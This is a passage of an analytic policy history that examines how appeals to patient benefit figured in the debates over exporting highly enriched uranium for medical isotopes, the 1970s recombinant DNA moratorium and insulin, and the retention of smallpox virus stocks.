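In his speech *Energy Policy Act of 2005*, Burr (2005) told the Senate that more than 14 million procedures a year in the United States required isotopes made from highly enriched uranium (HEU). He said American patients and doctors were "100 percent reliant" on imported isotopes. According to Burr, only Argentina was making medical isotopes from low-enriched uranium (LEU) targets, and it could not meet its own needs, while Indonesia had given up testing an American LEU design. He said an earlier supply interruption in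 Canada had forced doctors to ration scans. He also said the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses HEU exports, had asked Congress for help, and he listed medical societies that supported the Act's section on medical isotopes.

Burr was right about the imports. *Medical Isotope Production Without Highly Enriched Uranium* (National Academies, 2009) confirmed that all the technetium-99m in American hospitals came from HEU targets. His figure of 14 million was probably too high, because it seems to include every nuclear medicine procedure. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources later counted 16 million such procedures a year and reported that two-thirds of them used technetium. By that proportion, Burr's figure should have been a little over 9 million.

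Schumer and Kyl wanted the Senate to strike the section, which would have left the 1992 law in force. Producers working towards LEU could then have kept buying HEU, so the proposal did not require cutting those patients off. Doctors were on both sides of the debate, and Physicians for Social Responsibility supported Schumer and Kyl, writing to ask Congress to keep the controls. The article *Congress, Lobbyists, and Industry Responsible for Weakening on Controls on Uranium Exports* (2006) later argued that the supply of isotopes "was never actually at risk" and that the change abandoned more than 25 years of American efforts to phase out trade in HEU.

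Burr tried to claim support from the best-known critic, Alan Kuperman of the Nuclear Control Institute, which campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons. Kuperman had written that the section was meant to keep the exports going but might end up stopping them, because one clause would end the special treatment once the Secretary of Energy certified that LEU production was ready. Burr read this out as proof that the section would speed up the switch to LEU. But Kuperman had described a possible unintended effect of the wording and had not endorsed the section.

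The two sides compared Burr's section with different alternatives. Burr talked as if the country would have no technetium scans without it, but the actual alternative was to allow exports on condition that producers worked towards using LEU. Compared with that, the section protected patients only from the chance that regulators would refuse a licence to an uncooperative producer. That chance was real, since the National Academies described the 1992 law as creating growing pressure to phase out the exports, but producers could have reduced it by cooperating.

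The Senate narrowly voted for Schumer's amendment, but the House version of the bill still contained the section, and the negotiators who merged the two versions restored it. President Bush signed the Energy Policy Act of 2005 that August. In the Act, Congress also asked the National Academies to find out whether producers could switch to LEU without raising their costs by 10% or more.

### Shortages in spite of HEU

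American hospitals did run short of technetium over the next five years, several times.

| When | What stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|
| November 2005 to April 2006 | The American generator factory of Mallinckrodt, a large supplier | Product recall |
| November to December 2007 | NRU reactor, Canada | Safety problems |
| August 2008 to February 2009 | High Flux Reactor, the Netherlands | Corrosion in the cooling system |
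| August 2008 | Processing plant, Belgium | Accidental release of radioactive iodine |
| May 2009 to August 2010 | NRU reactor, Canada | Leak of heavy water |
| From February 2010, for several months | High Flux Reactor, the Netherlands | Repairs |

The National Academies reported that in the first years of this period, some hospitals and clinics had to postpone or cancel scans. None of these interruptions happened because a producer lacked highly enriched uranium. The United States depended on two reactors for its molybdenum, both more than 40 years old, and the one in Canada supplied about 60% of it. Canada had been building two reactors, Maple I and Maple II, that could have met essentially all of the world's demand, but it abandoned them in May 2008 because of technical problems.

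Burr was right that the supply was fragile, but easier access to HEU did little to make it more reliable. He had mentioned a better explanation himself when he said that there was little profit in making isotopes. Few companies therefore wanted to pay for a new reactor, whichever uranium it would use.

Shortages have continued since the switch to LEU. In late 2024 engineers found a deformed pipe at the Dutch reactor and delayed its restart while other reactors were down for maintenance. Hospitals again had to reschedule scans.

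### The 10% test

In 2009, the National Academies had no doubt that low-enriched uranium (LEU) worked, since Argentina had used it for both fuel and targets since 2002. On the harder question of whether the big producers could switch at a reasonable cost, the committee concluded that they could, with an increase of less than 10%. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *High-volume production of Mo-99 appears feasible with low-grade uranium*, the committee also found that a 10% rise in the price of molybdenum would barely change the cost of a scan but would give producers substantial money for the conversion.

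But the committee saw no sign that the large producers were switching. They had "no good business reason" to, because they already had a working process and the public bore most of the risk of theft.

The committee did not recommend cutting off HEU at once. In 2009 LEU producers could not have met American demand, and the committee thought a full conversion would take seven to ten years. Dependence on HEU was therefore close to total in the short run, but would end within about a decade if producers converted. A ban would have cancelled millions of scans in 2009 but might cancel very few by 2019.

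Robert Atcher, president of the main American society for nuclear medicine, supported the aim of conversion but called the economic data "suspect". He also complained that the report did nothing to secure a reliable American supply. The committee largely shared this concern and considered reliability much more important than keeping the cost increase below 10%.

### How the producers converted

An LEU target makes only about a fifth as much molybdenum as an HEU target of the same design, because it contains much less uranium-235. The National Academies described how the Belgian producer, the National Institute of Radioelements (IRE), and Mallinckrodt, which made its molybdenum in the Netherlands, recovered most of the loss. Both producers packed more uranium into each cubic centimetre of the target's core and made the core larger. Together with changes in how the reactors exposed the targets,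 this raised the yield to about 80% of that from HEU. They planned to make up most of the rest by processing more targets.

Producers also ran into chemical problems that nobody had predicted. The new targets' harder aluminium casing contained magnesium, which formed a fine sludge and clogged the filters. Radioactive tungsten turned up in the finished molybdenum, and engineers eventually traced it to the electrodes used to weld the targets shut. One supplier estimated that each company was spending $25 million to $40 million on the switch, a figure the National Academies could not check. Burr had been right that the Argentine process was not a ready-made replacement for large-scale production.

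### The deadline, the money and the escape clause

In November 2009 the House voted 400 to 17 for a bill to phase out exports of HEU for medical isotopes and pay for American production without HEU. The measure became law three years later, when President Obama signed the American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012 on 2 January 2013. The Act banned the exports after seven years, but let the Secretary of Energy postpone the ban for up to six more years by certifying that there was not enough molybdenum from other sources and that exporting HEU was the best temporary remedy.

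The deadline gave producers a business reason to switch to LEU targets, which they had lacked. IRE and Mallinckrodt used American HEU and stood to lose their supply. They began developing LEU targets in 2010, after the House had voted for a ban but before the Act passed. The deadline was not the only cause, though. South Africa's NTP Radioisotopes used South African uranium, which the ban could not affect, yet it had started on LEU targets in 2007 and was selling molybdenum from them by June 2011.

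American subsidies had mixed results. The Department of Energy offered companies up to $25 million per agreement to make molybdenum in the United States. The department wanted substantial production capacity by 2013, but by 2016 none of the companies had reached the target and two of the first four had suspended their projects. In 2018 the Senate voted 95 to 2 to set aside more money for domestic production, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 133*. The same year, regulators approved a system from NorthStar, one of the subsidised firms.

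Help for foreign producers seems to have achieved more. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs these programmes within the Department of Energy, gave them money and technical assistance. NNSA reports that NTP finished converting in 2017 and the former Mallinckrodt business, by then called Curium, in 2018. Australia's producer had always used LEU targets. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, also began paying hospitals an extra $10 for each dose of technetium made without HEU.

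In 2016 IRE expected to finish converting by the end of 2019, but the Belgian regulator did not approve production with LEU until April 2020, three months after the American deadline. In the Department of Energy's *Exports of U.S-Origin Highly Enriched Uranium for Medical Isotope Production* (2020), Secretary Dan Brouillette certified that the supply of molybdenum made without HEU was still insufficient. He limited the postponement to two years from 2 January 2020, although the law allowed six.

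The escape clause worked as intended. Without it, the ban would have applied to a large producer that did not yet have permission to use the alternative. IRE might have managed for a while on uranium it already held, but patients would have borne the risk if it had not. The drawback was that American HEU exports for isotopes remained legal for nearly two more years.

Critics had feared that an exception would undermine the ban. Mehta reported in *Loophole in Senate Bill May Create Nuclear Risks* that more than a dozen medical and nuclear experts had warned Congress about a loophole in the version the Senate passed in 2011. Officials ended up using the postponement only once. On 20 December 2021, the Secretaries of Energy and Health jointly certified that there was enough molybdenum made without HEU for American patients, which brought the ban into force. By then, the Department of Energy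 had awarded American companies more than $200 million, according to its *U.S. Secretaries of Energy and Health and Human Services Jointly Certify Sufficient* (2021).

IRE finished its conversion in March 2023. It told World Nuclear News, in *Mo-99 production reaches non-proliferation milestone*, that the change had not reduced its production capacity. The National Academies had predicted that conversion would take seven to ten years. Most of the industry converted within that time, but the last conversion, IRE's, came 14 years after the prediction.

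Burr's claim that patients depended on HEU was true of the factories that existed in 2005. The scans themselves did not require HEU, and Burr did not quite say that they did, since he told the Senate that everyone wanted LEU. His section removed the pressure to convert while the alternative was still undeveloped. It is hard to say how long this delayed conversion, because the large producers did little to convert in the five years after 2005 but had also failed to convert in the 13 years before, when the stricter law applied. The scans continued under the later Act, which set a deadline, allowed it to be postponed, and provided funding.

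### The Belgian reactor that still burns HEU

The conversion of 2023 covered the targets at the major producers but not reactor fuel. BR2, a Belgian research reactor that started up in 1963, makes about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99. It exposes LEU targets to neutrons from a core that still runs on HEU. The United States supplies the fuel, which is enriched to 93%, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Belgian BR2 reactor prepares conversion to LEU fuel* (2026). American regulators approved the latest export licence in May 2023, more than a year after the ban on exporting HEU for medical isotopes took effect. Russia also remained outside the conversion. In 2016 it was making molybdenum-99 from HEU targets in HEU-fuelled reactors, mostly for its own hospitals, and had announced no date for converting.

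BR2 is difficult to convert because its operators rearrange the core between runs to suit different users, and engineers have to show that the new fuel is safe in every arrangement. The reactor makes isotopes, tests materials and treats silicon for electronics. Its operator, the research centre SCK CEN, first tried three LEU fuel elements in 2023. The French company Framatome delivered three more test assemblies in April 2025, and World Nuclear News' *Framatome to supply low-enriched fuel for Belgium's BR2 research reactor* reports that they ran without defects.

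Closing BR2 until the new fuel is ready would remove a quarter of the world's molybdenum supply, so the medical case for letting it run in the meantime is strong. That case justifies running it only for as long as the conversion needs, and the conversion date has already slipped. NNSA had expected the switch in 2026. SCK CEN applied for approval that April, but as of 30 September the reactor had not converted. *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (gHale, 2026) reports that SCK CEN hopes to get the regulator's approval in 2027 and begin converting soon afterwards.

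## Recombinant DNA and the promise of insulin

When biologists learned to splice genes in the early 1970s, nobody knew whether the technique was dangerous, whereas everyone in the disputes over uranium knew what a bomb could do. In July 1974, some of the field's leading researchers asked scientists around the world to stop certain experiments. Supporters of the technique promised that it would supply insulin to people with diabetes, and in 1982 the American drug company Eli Lilly won approval for insulin made by bacteria. Because the halt was short and the medicine followed soon afterwards, this is a rare case in which it is possible to estimate how much a moratorium harms patients.

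### How gene splicing works and what biologists feared

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses to make a protein. Insulin, the hormone that controls blood sugar, is one such protein. In 1972 researchers in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at one particular sequence and leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces it cuts can join. The next year Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the enzyme to combine genes in a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. They put the plasmid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and the bacteria passed the new combination on to their descendants. Biologists call DNA joined this way recombinant DNA.

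With the right human gene in the plasmid, a vat of bacteria could in principle make a human protein. But the same method could produce a germ unlike any in nature. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the alarm to 1971, when Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned Berg to object that the bacterium lives in people's intestines. If it escaped, it might carry the tumour virus's genes from one person to the next. Berg postponed the experiment.

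There were reasons both to doubt this danger and to take it seriously. Millions of people had already received SV40 by accident in contaminated polio vaccine, and doctors had seen no change in their cancer rates. The usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, came from a patient in the 1920s, and British researchers had evidence that it seldom passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. But few molecular biologists had any training with dangerous germs, and some still moved virus cultures by sucking them into a glass tube by mouth.

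Francis Black of Yale made an early version of the argument from benefits in January 1973, at a conference on the risks of tumour viruses. He said that five or ten deaths in the course of the research might be "a small price" for the lives that controlling cancer would save. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, disagreed. He said the dead could easily be people who had no connection to the experiments and would have no share in the fame.

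### From the moratorium to the Cambridge ordinance

Boyer described the new method at a scientific meeting in June 1973, and the participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into its dangers. The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee publicly asked scientists everywhere in July 1974 to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. For experiments that put ordinary animal genes into bacteria, the committee asked only that scientists weigh them carefully. The moratorium therefore never formally covered moving an insulin gene into *E. coli*, although many laboratories stopped more work than the committee had asked them to.

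About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. The organisers wanted them to focus on the hazards and say little about the benefits. The scientists agreed that most work could resume with safeguards matched to the estimated danger, and that a few experiments should still wait. They wanted sealed rooms, filtered air, and bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist at Britain's Medical Research Council, promoted this last safeguard as biological containment. Four or five people voted against the final statement. One was Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium but now wanted it lifted without such detailed rules.

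The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Full guidelines followed in June 1976, sorting experiments into four levels of physical containment, from P1, little more than ordinary good practice, to P4, which required the equivalent of a military germ-warfare laboratory.

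That month, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned from a local newspaper that Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of the university, called a public hearing. After a second hearing in July, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). The council later extended the moratorium by three months. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could continue work at the two lower levels.

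The council also appointed a review board of Cambridge residents, none of whom did research of this kind. They included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and two physicians. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's, and in February the council put nearly all of its recommendations into an ordinance. The additions to the NIH's rules included monitoring for escaped organisms and a city committee on biological hazards. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reprints the board's statement that benefits could not justify exposing the public to risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks".

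### The promise of insulin and the replies to it

Insulin was a natural example for supporters. It is a small protein, so its gene is fairly easy to handle, and its medical use was well known. When the chemist Har Gobind Khorana announced in 1976 that his team had built a working gene from chemicals, the journal *Science* reported the suggestion that putting an insulin gene in *E. coli* would let manufacturers harvest the protein from fermentation tanks instead of animals. Eli Lilly, the main American producer of animal insulin, sent scientists to testify in both houses of Congress. Irving Johnson, Lilly's vice-president of research, recalled in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* (1983) that with supplies uncertain and demand rising, finding an alternative had seemed "not only prudent but a responsibility as well".

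George Wald, a Harvard biologist with a Nobel Prize for his work on vision, answered the medical argument at a public debate in Cambridge in 1976. He said in *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* that many infectious diseases had been declining long before sulfa drugs and antibiotics, because people had better food, sanitation and water, "not primarily because of basic research". This was a fair reply to general promises about public health, but it did not answer the case for insulin, since clean water does not help a child whose pancreas has stopped making the hormone.

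Wald's stronger argument was that the work should move out of universities and crowded cities into one or a few national or regional laboratories, where the workers' health would be monitored. His own building at Harvard was infested with tiny red ants that nobody could get rid of, although every level of the NIH rules required insect control. He also cited a report of 423 infections and three deaths in 25 years at the army's Fort Detrick laboratories, under the most careful containment. Patients could still have received insulin under Wald's plan, so supporters who cited insulin also had to show that a few isolated laboratories would be too slow.

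Robert Sinsheimer, who headed the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, feared a slower harm than an epidemic. As far as anyone knew, bacteria and higher organisms had exchanged very few genes during evolution. He thought that breaching this barrier could have consequences that no laboratory test would reveal, and he too wanted to confine the work to a few places with the strictest containment. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose measurements had helped Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA, objected on moral grounds. People could stop splitting the atom, he wrote in a letter to *Science* in June 1976, but "you cannot recall a new form of life". He asked what right scientists had to put such a burden on people not yet born. More insulin would not have answered his objection that one generation was taking an irreversible risk on behalf of the next.

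Members of Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists, were the most sceptical about the medicines. Its Boston group wrote in 1976 of the "alleged improvement of public health" and demanded a national moratorium on all work that combined genes from organisms not known to exchange them. It would last until the country had democratic procedures for deciding such questions, a new assessment of the risks and alternative techniques. The group wanted this done before investment in the technology grew. A year later Park and Thacher, two of its members, wrote that promises of new drugs ought to make people look at the social and economic causes of disease. They also pointed out that the careers of the scientists who estimated the benefits depended on the research.

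Forecasts from people with a stake in a technology need checking, but in this case they were too cautious. According to the journal *Nature*, even optimists in 1975 would have expected commercial use to take a decade. In 1977 the president of Cetus, an early biotechnology company, thought genetically engineered insulin was at least five years away. Lilly won approval for it five years later.

### Was animal insulin running out?

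Since the 1920s, manufacturers had extracted insulin from cattle and pig pancreases bought from slaughterhouses. The supply therefore depended on how much meat people ate rather than on how many had diabetes. Johnson wrote that Lilly began to worry about this in the early 1970s. The American supply of glands fell sharply between 1970 and 1975 and stayed at the lower level. Meanwhile, the number of Americans on insulin was growing by 5 to 6% a year, fast enough to double in about 13 years. Johnson took the growth figure from the National Diabetes Advisory Board's 1978 study of insulin supply and demand.

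But rising demand and a flat supply cause a shortage only when the spare glands run out. Genentech's *Cloning Insulin*, a company history, says Lilly needed the glands of 56 million animals a year to meet American demand. That is about 28 animals for each of the two million Americans on insulin. American slaughterhouses killed well over 100 million cattle and pigs a year in the late 1970s, so Lilly needed roughly half of their glands. If demand had kept growing at 5 or 6% a year, it would have needed nearly all of them by the early 1990s. This calculation is rough because a cow's pancreas is bigger than a pig's, and manufacturers could have imported glands or learned to extract more insulin from each one.

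The problem was real but more than a decade away. In early 1981, Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* reported that drug makers "can easily meet current demand" from cows and pigs. Johnson wrote cautiously that nobody could accurately predict the supply of glands and that Lilly was asking whether there would someday be too few. Later accounts dropped this caution, and Genetic Literacy Project's *Happy 43rd birthday, GMO insulin* (2025) still refers to a "crisis" in the early 1970s.

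Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* goes too far the other way and calls the concern unfounded. It also claims that the prospect of a shortage persuaded political leaders to let restrictions fall in 1976 and 1977. The dates do not fit this claim well, because the NIH issued its restrictions in 1976 and did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978, after bacteria had already made human insulin.

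Lilly's concern was justified in the long run. Tens of millions of people now inject insulin, and at 28 animals per person per year, they would need the glands of more than a billion animals annually. The shortage was a good reason to develop another source by about 1990, but not to refuse a pause of a year or two in 1974, when no patient was at risk of going without insulin.

### Human insulin from bacteria and from pigs

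Junod (2007), a historian at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes Lilly's product, Humulin, as the first recombinant DNA drug that the agency approved. Lilly applied in May 1982, and the FDA approved the drug five months later, helped by doctors' sixty years of experience with beef and pork insulin. By the mid-1990s Humulin accounted for over 60% of American insulin sales.

Another human insulin came out in 1982, the same year as Humulin, and making it required no gene splicing. Pig insulin differs from human insulin in just one of its 51 amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Novo, a Danish manufacturer, used an enzyme to swap that one for the human version and sold the result as human insulin. Diabetes on the Net dates the first such conversion to 1972, a decade earlier.

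Without recombinant DNA, then, patients would still have had human insulin in 1982. Johnson mentions a few people who might have been worse off without Humulin because they were hypersensitive to both animal insulin and the converted kind but tolerated the bacterial kind well. Supply was the more important difference. Novo's process began with pig pancreases, so it could not have relieved a shortage of pancreases and would have made beef glands useless.

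It is also doubtful that most patients gained much from human insulin. Johnson reported that people who switched to Humulin from mixed beef and pork insulin had 70% less insulin bound to antibodies in their blood, but he said the clinical importance of this was unclear. A Cochrane review by Bernd Richter and Gudrun Neises, last updated in 2005, covered 45 randomised trials with 2,156 participants. They found no significant difference between human and animal insulin in how well blood sugar was controlled or how often it fell dangerously low. Most of the trials were of poor quality, and none assessed deaths or long-term complications such as blindness. They could have missed a small advantage, but probably not a large one.

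Diabetics already had insulin from slaughtered animals, so recombinant insulin brought them almost no net benefit in its first years. The benefit grew only as demand for insulin exceeded what slaughterhouses could supply.

### Medicines that came after insulin

In the 1970s, supporters of recombinant DNA could not have named most of the medicines that eventually became the strongest argument for it. The list below is biased because it consists of successes chosen in hindsight, but it shows how much medicines varied in their dependence on the technology.

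| Medicine | What patients had before | What recombinant DNA added |
|---|---|---|
| Growth hormone (1985) | Hormone from the pituitary glands of corpses, always scarce | Plentiful supply without the risk of prion disease |
| Hepatitis B vaccine (1986) | An effective vaccine made from the blood of infected people | A supply that did not need infected blood |
| Factor VIII for haemophilia (1992) | Clotting factor from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors | Far less exposure to viruses in donated blood |
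| Insulin analogues (from 1996) | Human and animal insulin | Versions that act faster or last longer |
| Engineered monoclonal antibodies (from the 1990s) | Mouse antibodies, which patients' immune systems attacked | Treatments that many patients can take for years |

Researchers in the 1970s foresaw making growth hormone in bacteria, and Lilly paid UCSF to work on it in 1978. They did not foresee the main reason for wanting it, which emerged in 1985, when doctors discovered that growth hormone from corpses had infected some patients with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease caused by misfolded proteins called prions. American doctors stopped using the corpse-derived hormone that spring, and the FDA approved Genentech's recombinant hormone in October.

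Haemophilia is a weaker example than it first seems, because the decisive improvement for patients came from an older technology. Pooled plasma infected thousands of haemophiliacs with HIV in the early 1980s, but manufacturers had learned to kill the virus with heat by the middle of the decade, several years before recombinant factor VIII went on sale. Monoclonal antibodies also began without gene splicing. Georges Köhler and César Milstein made the first ones in 1975 by fusing cells, but researchers needed recombinant DNA to replace most of the mouse protein with human protein so that patients could tolerate them.

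The insulin analogues come closest to the original promise. HCPLive's *The History and Consequences of Discovering Insulin* notes that the human insulins of 1982 could not act as quickly after an injection as the pancreas does after a meal. Once manufacturers had the gene, they could alter it to make insulins that do not occur in nature. Diabetics did gain from recombinant DNA, but much of the gain came from products that nobody was advertising in 1976.

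### What the restraint cost

The restraints on recombinant DNA research between Berg's letter and the NIH guidelines differed in what they stopped. Treating them separately is therefore more accurate than describing the whole period as a two-year moratorium, as writers often do.

| Restraint | How long it lasted | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary moratorium | July 1974 to February 1975 | Two kinds of experiment, worldwide |
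| Interim rules | February 1975 to June 1976 | Experiments without the safeguards agreed at Asilomar |
| Cambridge moratorium | Six months from July 1976 | P3 and P4 work in one city |
| First NIH guidelines | June 1976 to the end of 1978 | Among much else, cloning natural human genes outside a P4 laboratory |
| 10-litre limit for Lilly's insulin | June to October 1979, from application to waiver | Growing the bacteria in larger tanks |

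The guidelines affected who won the race to make human insulin. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, follows the three main groups. Teams at Harvard and UCSF wanted to copy the natural gene, which would also teach them how genes work. They started with rat insulin genes, which were less strictly regulated. The third group worked for Genentech, which Boyer had founded with the investor Robert Swanson in 1976. The company hired chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build the human gene from scratch.

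UCSF researchers cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977. They had first used a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but not yet certified. They stopped when the laboratory's director learned of this, and repeated the work about two months later with a certified plasmid. Harvard's bacteria were making rat insulin by the summer of 1978. Both groups needed stricter containment for the human gene than they had at home, so they went abroad.

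Walter Gilbert took three Harvard colleagues to Porton Down, a military research centre in England, where they could use a suitable laboratory for one month. Their genetic material had become contaminated as they prepared to travel, but they discovered this only after a good deal of work, and the month was too short to start again. Alex Ullrich of UCSF went to a Lilly laboratory in France and also failed, partly because his materials became contaminated on the way.

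Genentech had no such trouble because the NIH rules did not cover genes made from chemicals, so its researchers could clone them in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. They produced human insulin from bacteria in the City of Hope laboratory on 24 August 1978. They made the molecule's two chains separately and then joined them.

The rules denied Harvard a fair chance of being first, but they probably delayed insulin for patients very little. Stern thinks a successful trip to Porton Down might have brought Harvard level with Genentech, though still much further from a marketable product. The exemption for synthetic genes also favored a method that turned out to be quick. In his 1976 speech, Wald had praised Khorana's care and remarked that it took him nine years to make one gene. By the following year, the City of Hope chemist Keiichi Itakura had cut the time for making a gene from years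 to weeks.

The delay from the earlier halt is harder to estimate. Lilly stopped its recombinant DNA work until after Asilomar, and some laboratories probably lost one or two years. But in the same period Gilbert and others developed fast ways to read DNA, and Khorana finished his gene. The insulin teams needed these methods, so an earlier start would not have saved them the full length of the pause. The 10-litre limit caused a delay of about four months, while Genentech was still working to increase the amount of insulin each cell produced. A reasonable guess is that the restraints together delayed bacterial insulin by a few months to two years.

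LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee set the whole field back by "2 or 3 years at the most".

A two-year delay to Humulin caused almost no deaths, because diabetics had animal insulin throughout. Delays to most of the later medicines also caused almost no deaths. Doctors had an effective hepatitis B vaccine from 1981, before the recombinant one, and recombinant factor VIII would have had to arrive about ten years earlier to prevent most of the HIV infections among people with hemophilia.

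Growth hormone is the most likely exception. More than a hundred French patients died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease after treatment with hormone taken from corpses, nearly all of them infected between late 1983 and the middle of 1985. A recombinant hormone might have spared some of them if it had been ready two years sooner. But the link to the moratorium is weak. Genentech had cloned the hormone by 1979, and trials and approval took up most of the next six years, with little urgency because the old product seemed safe. France also kept using pituitary hormone, with extra purification, after the American approval. Still, defenders of a technology have this kind of loss in mind when they warn about delay, and nobody in 1974 could have included it in a calculation.

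Science for the People set no end date for its moratorium, and a halt of ten or twenty years would have deprived patients of treatments that had no good substitute. The group suggested that biologists look for ways to isolate genes without making new organisms. Biologists found such a method in the 1980s, the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA in a test tube. But copying a gene does not produce its protein, and manufacturers still needed living cells with foreign genes in them to make proteins by the kilogram.

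### Why the fears receded

Experts on gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, because it had lived in laboratories so long that it survived poorly in people. That year, biologists also discovered that most genes of higher organisms contain long interruptions, which bacteria cannot remove. A random piece of animal DNA would therefore seldom produce a working protein in *E. coli*. To test the original fear directly, NIH scientists then put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 in a P4 laboratory and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

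Scientists changed their minds partly for other reasons. By 1977 Congress was considering bills with heavy fines, and Park and Thacher report that most of the molecular biologists at a conference that June said earlier warnings, including their own, had been exaggerated. They had an obvious interest in saying so. The experiments on mice are better evidence because anyone could check them.

Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975 and had to enforce the guidelines, insisted that people should judge Asilomar without counting either the accidents that never happened or the medicines that came later. By that standard the pause was sensible, because in 1974 nobody could quantify the risk and patients already had insulin. The potential benefits were a good reason not to ban the technique, though insulin was not the best example of them, but they were almost no reason to refuse a pause.

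The rules of 1976 are harder to defend, because they stayed in force for about a year and a half after the Falmouth meeting. Walters thought their strictness had mattered less than the lack of a clear process for revising them. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, was complaining that the NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly. Fredrickson wrote in his memoir that the restrictions had also made it harder to find out how large the risks were, because the experiments that could have shown this were often forbidden.

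Nearly all of this debate was about accidents. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked with Gilbert as a student, told The Harvard Crimson that the participants "completely ignored" the possibility of deliberate misuse. That is a little unfair to Science for the People, which had wanted its moratorium to cover research on biological weapons. But the evidence that calmed people was about a feeble laboratory strain that could hardly survive in the gut, so it offers no reassurance about someone who deliberately chooses a more dangerous organism, or about research that has to begin with one.

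## Keeping the smallpox virus to develop drugs and vaccines

Researchers who spliced genes could calm the public by working with a weak strain of bacteria, but some tests of smallpox medicines require the smallpox virus itself. Smallpox killed up to 30% of those who caught it, and an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century. A vaccination campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) ended the disease. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in 1980 WHO's governing body, the World Health Assembly, declared smallpox eradicated.

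Two government laboratories still keep frozen samples of the smallpox virus, variola. One belongs to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other is Vector, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk. Virologists call the samples live because they could infect someone if thawed.

The argument from benefits is unusual here because the medicines would treat a disease that nobody has. Medical isotopes helped people who would have been ill even if nobody had built a bomb, whereas a smallpox drug helps hardly anyone unless smallpox returns. Since the stored virus is one possible source of an outbreak, those who defend keeping it have to show that smallpox could also come from somewhere else.

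### Three decades of postponement

Janet Parker, the last person to die of smallpox, caught it in Britain in 1978, a year after the case in Somalia. She was a medical photographer who worked in a Birmingham University building that also housed a smallpox laboratory. Her death made other laboratories more willing to give up their samples, and by 1983 all the known stocks were in the United States and the Soviet Union.

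WHO's experts wanted to destroy the remaining virus stocks. In September 1994 a ten-member committee unanimously agreed that the danger from biological warfare or an accidental outbreak outweighed the value of research, according to Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*. Two years later the World Health Assembly scheduled the destruction for June 1999.

A month before that date, the Assembly allowed the two laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest for more research. In 2002 it extended the permission without a new deadline, provided the research had definite aims and a time limit. *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus* (Tanne, 2005) reports that it again postponed destroying the stocks in 2005. By 2011 the United States and Russia wanted to wait until 2016 before setting a date. Iran led the opposition, and MyJoyOnline's *Smallpox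 decision deferred again* records the compromise to resume the discussion in 2014. The Assembly did not settle the matter in 2014, 2016 or 2019.

Through most of these delays, the Assembly still said that the laboratories should eventually destroy the virus. In 2024 it endorsed keeping the stocks for further research. The next review is due by 2029, thirty years after the original date for destruction.

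### Who wanted the virus destroyed

Donald Henderson, the American doctor who had led the eradication campaign, was among the best-known supporters of destroying the virus. He argued that once the official stocks were gone, the world could treat anyone who still had the virus as a criminal. Iran and many developing countries also wanted a date for destruction. So did two campaigning organisations, the Third World Network and the People's Health Movement, which said that the approved research was nearly finished. They and a church group complained in the People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that the number of research projects was growing when it should have been falling towards zero.

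Their worry about accidents was reasonable. In 2014 workers at an American facility found 16 old vials labelled as smallpox or suspected of containing it. Six held live virus, which the CDC later destroyed in front of witnesses, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). A gas explosion damaged part of Vector in September 2019, a few months after WHO inspected the site, though Russian officials said the room held no dangerous germs. WHO inspectors have repeatedly found both laboratories secure. On their visit to the CDC in April and May 2026, they saw nothing that needed immediate correction.

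The American and Russian governments wanted to keep the virus, and so did many of the scientists who worked on it. They mainly feared a hidden stock. In the 1990s a Soviet defector said that his country had produced smallpox as a weapon, and nobody could be sure that every sample had reached the two official freezers. The forgotten vials of 2014 also support their case, because they show that a laboratory can have the virus without its staff knowing. The Independent pointed out that neither government could be certain the other had destroyed everything.

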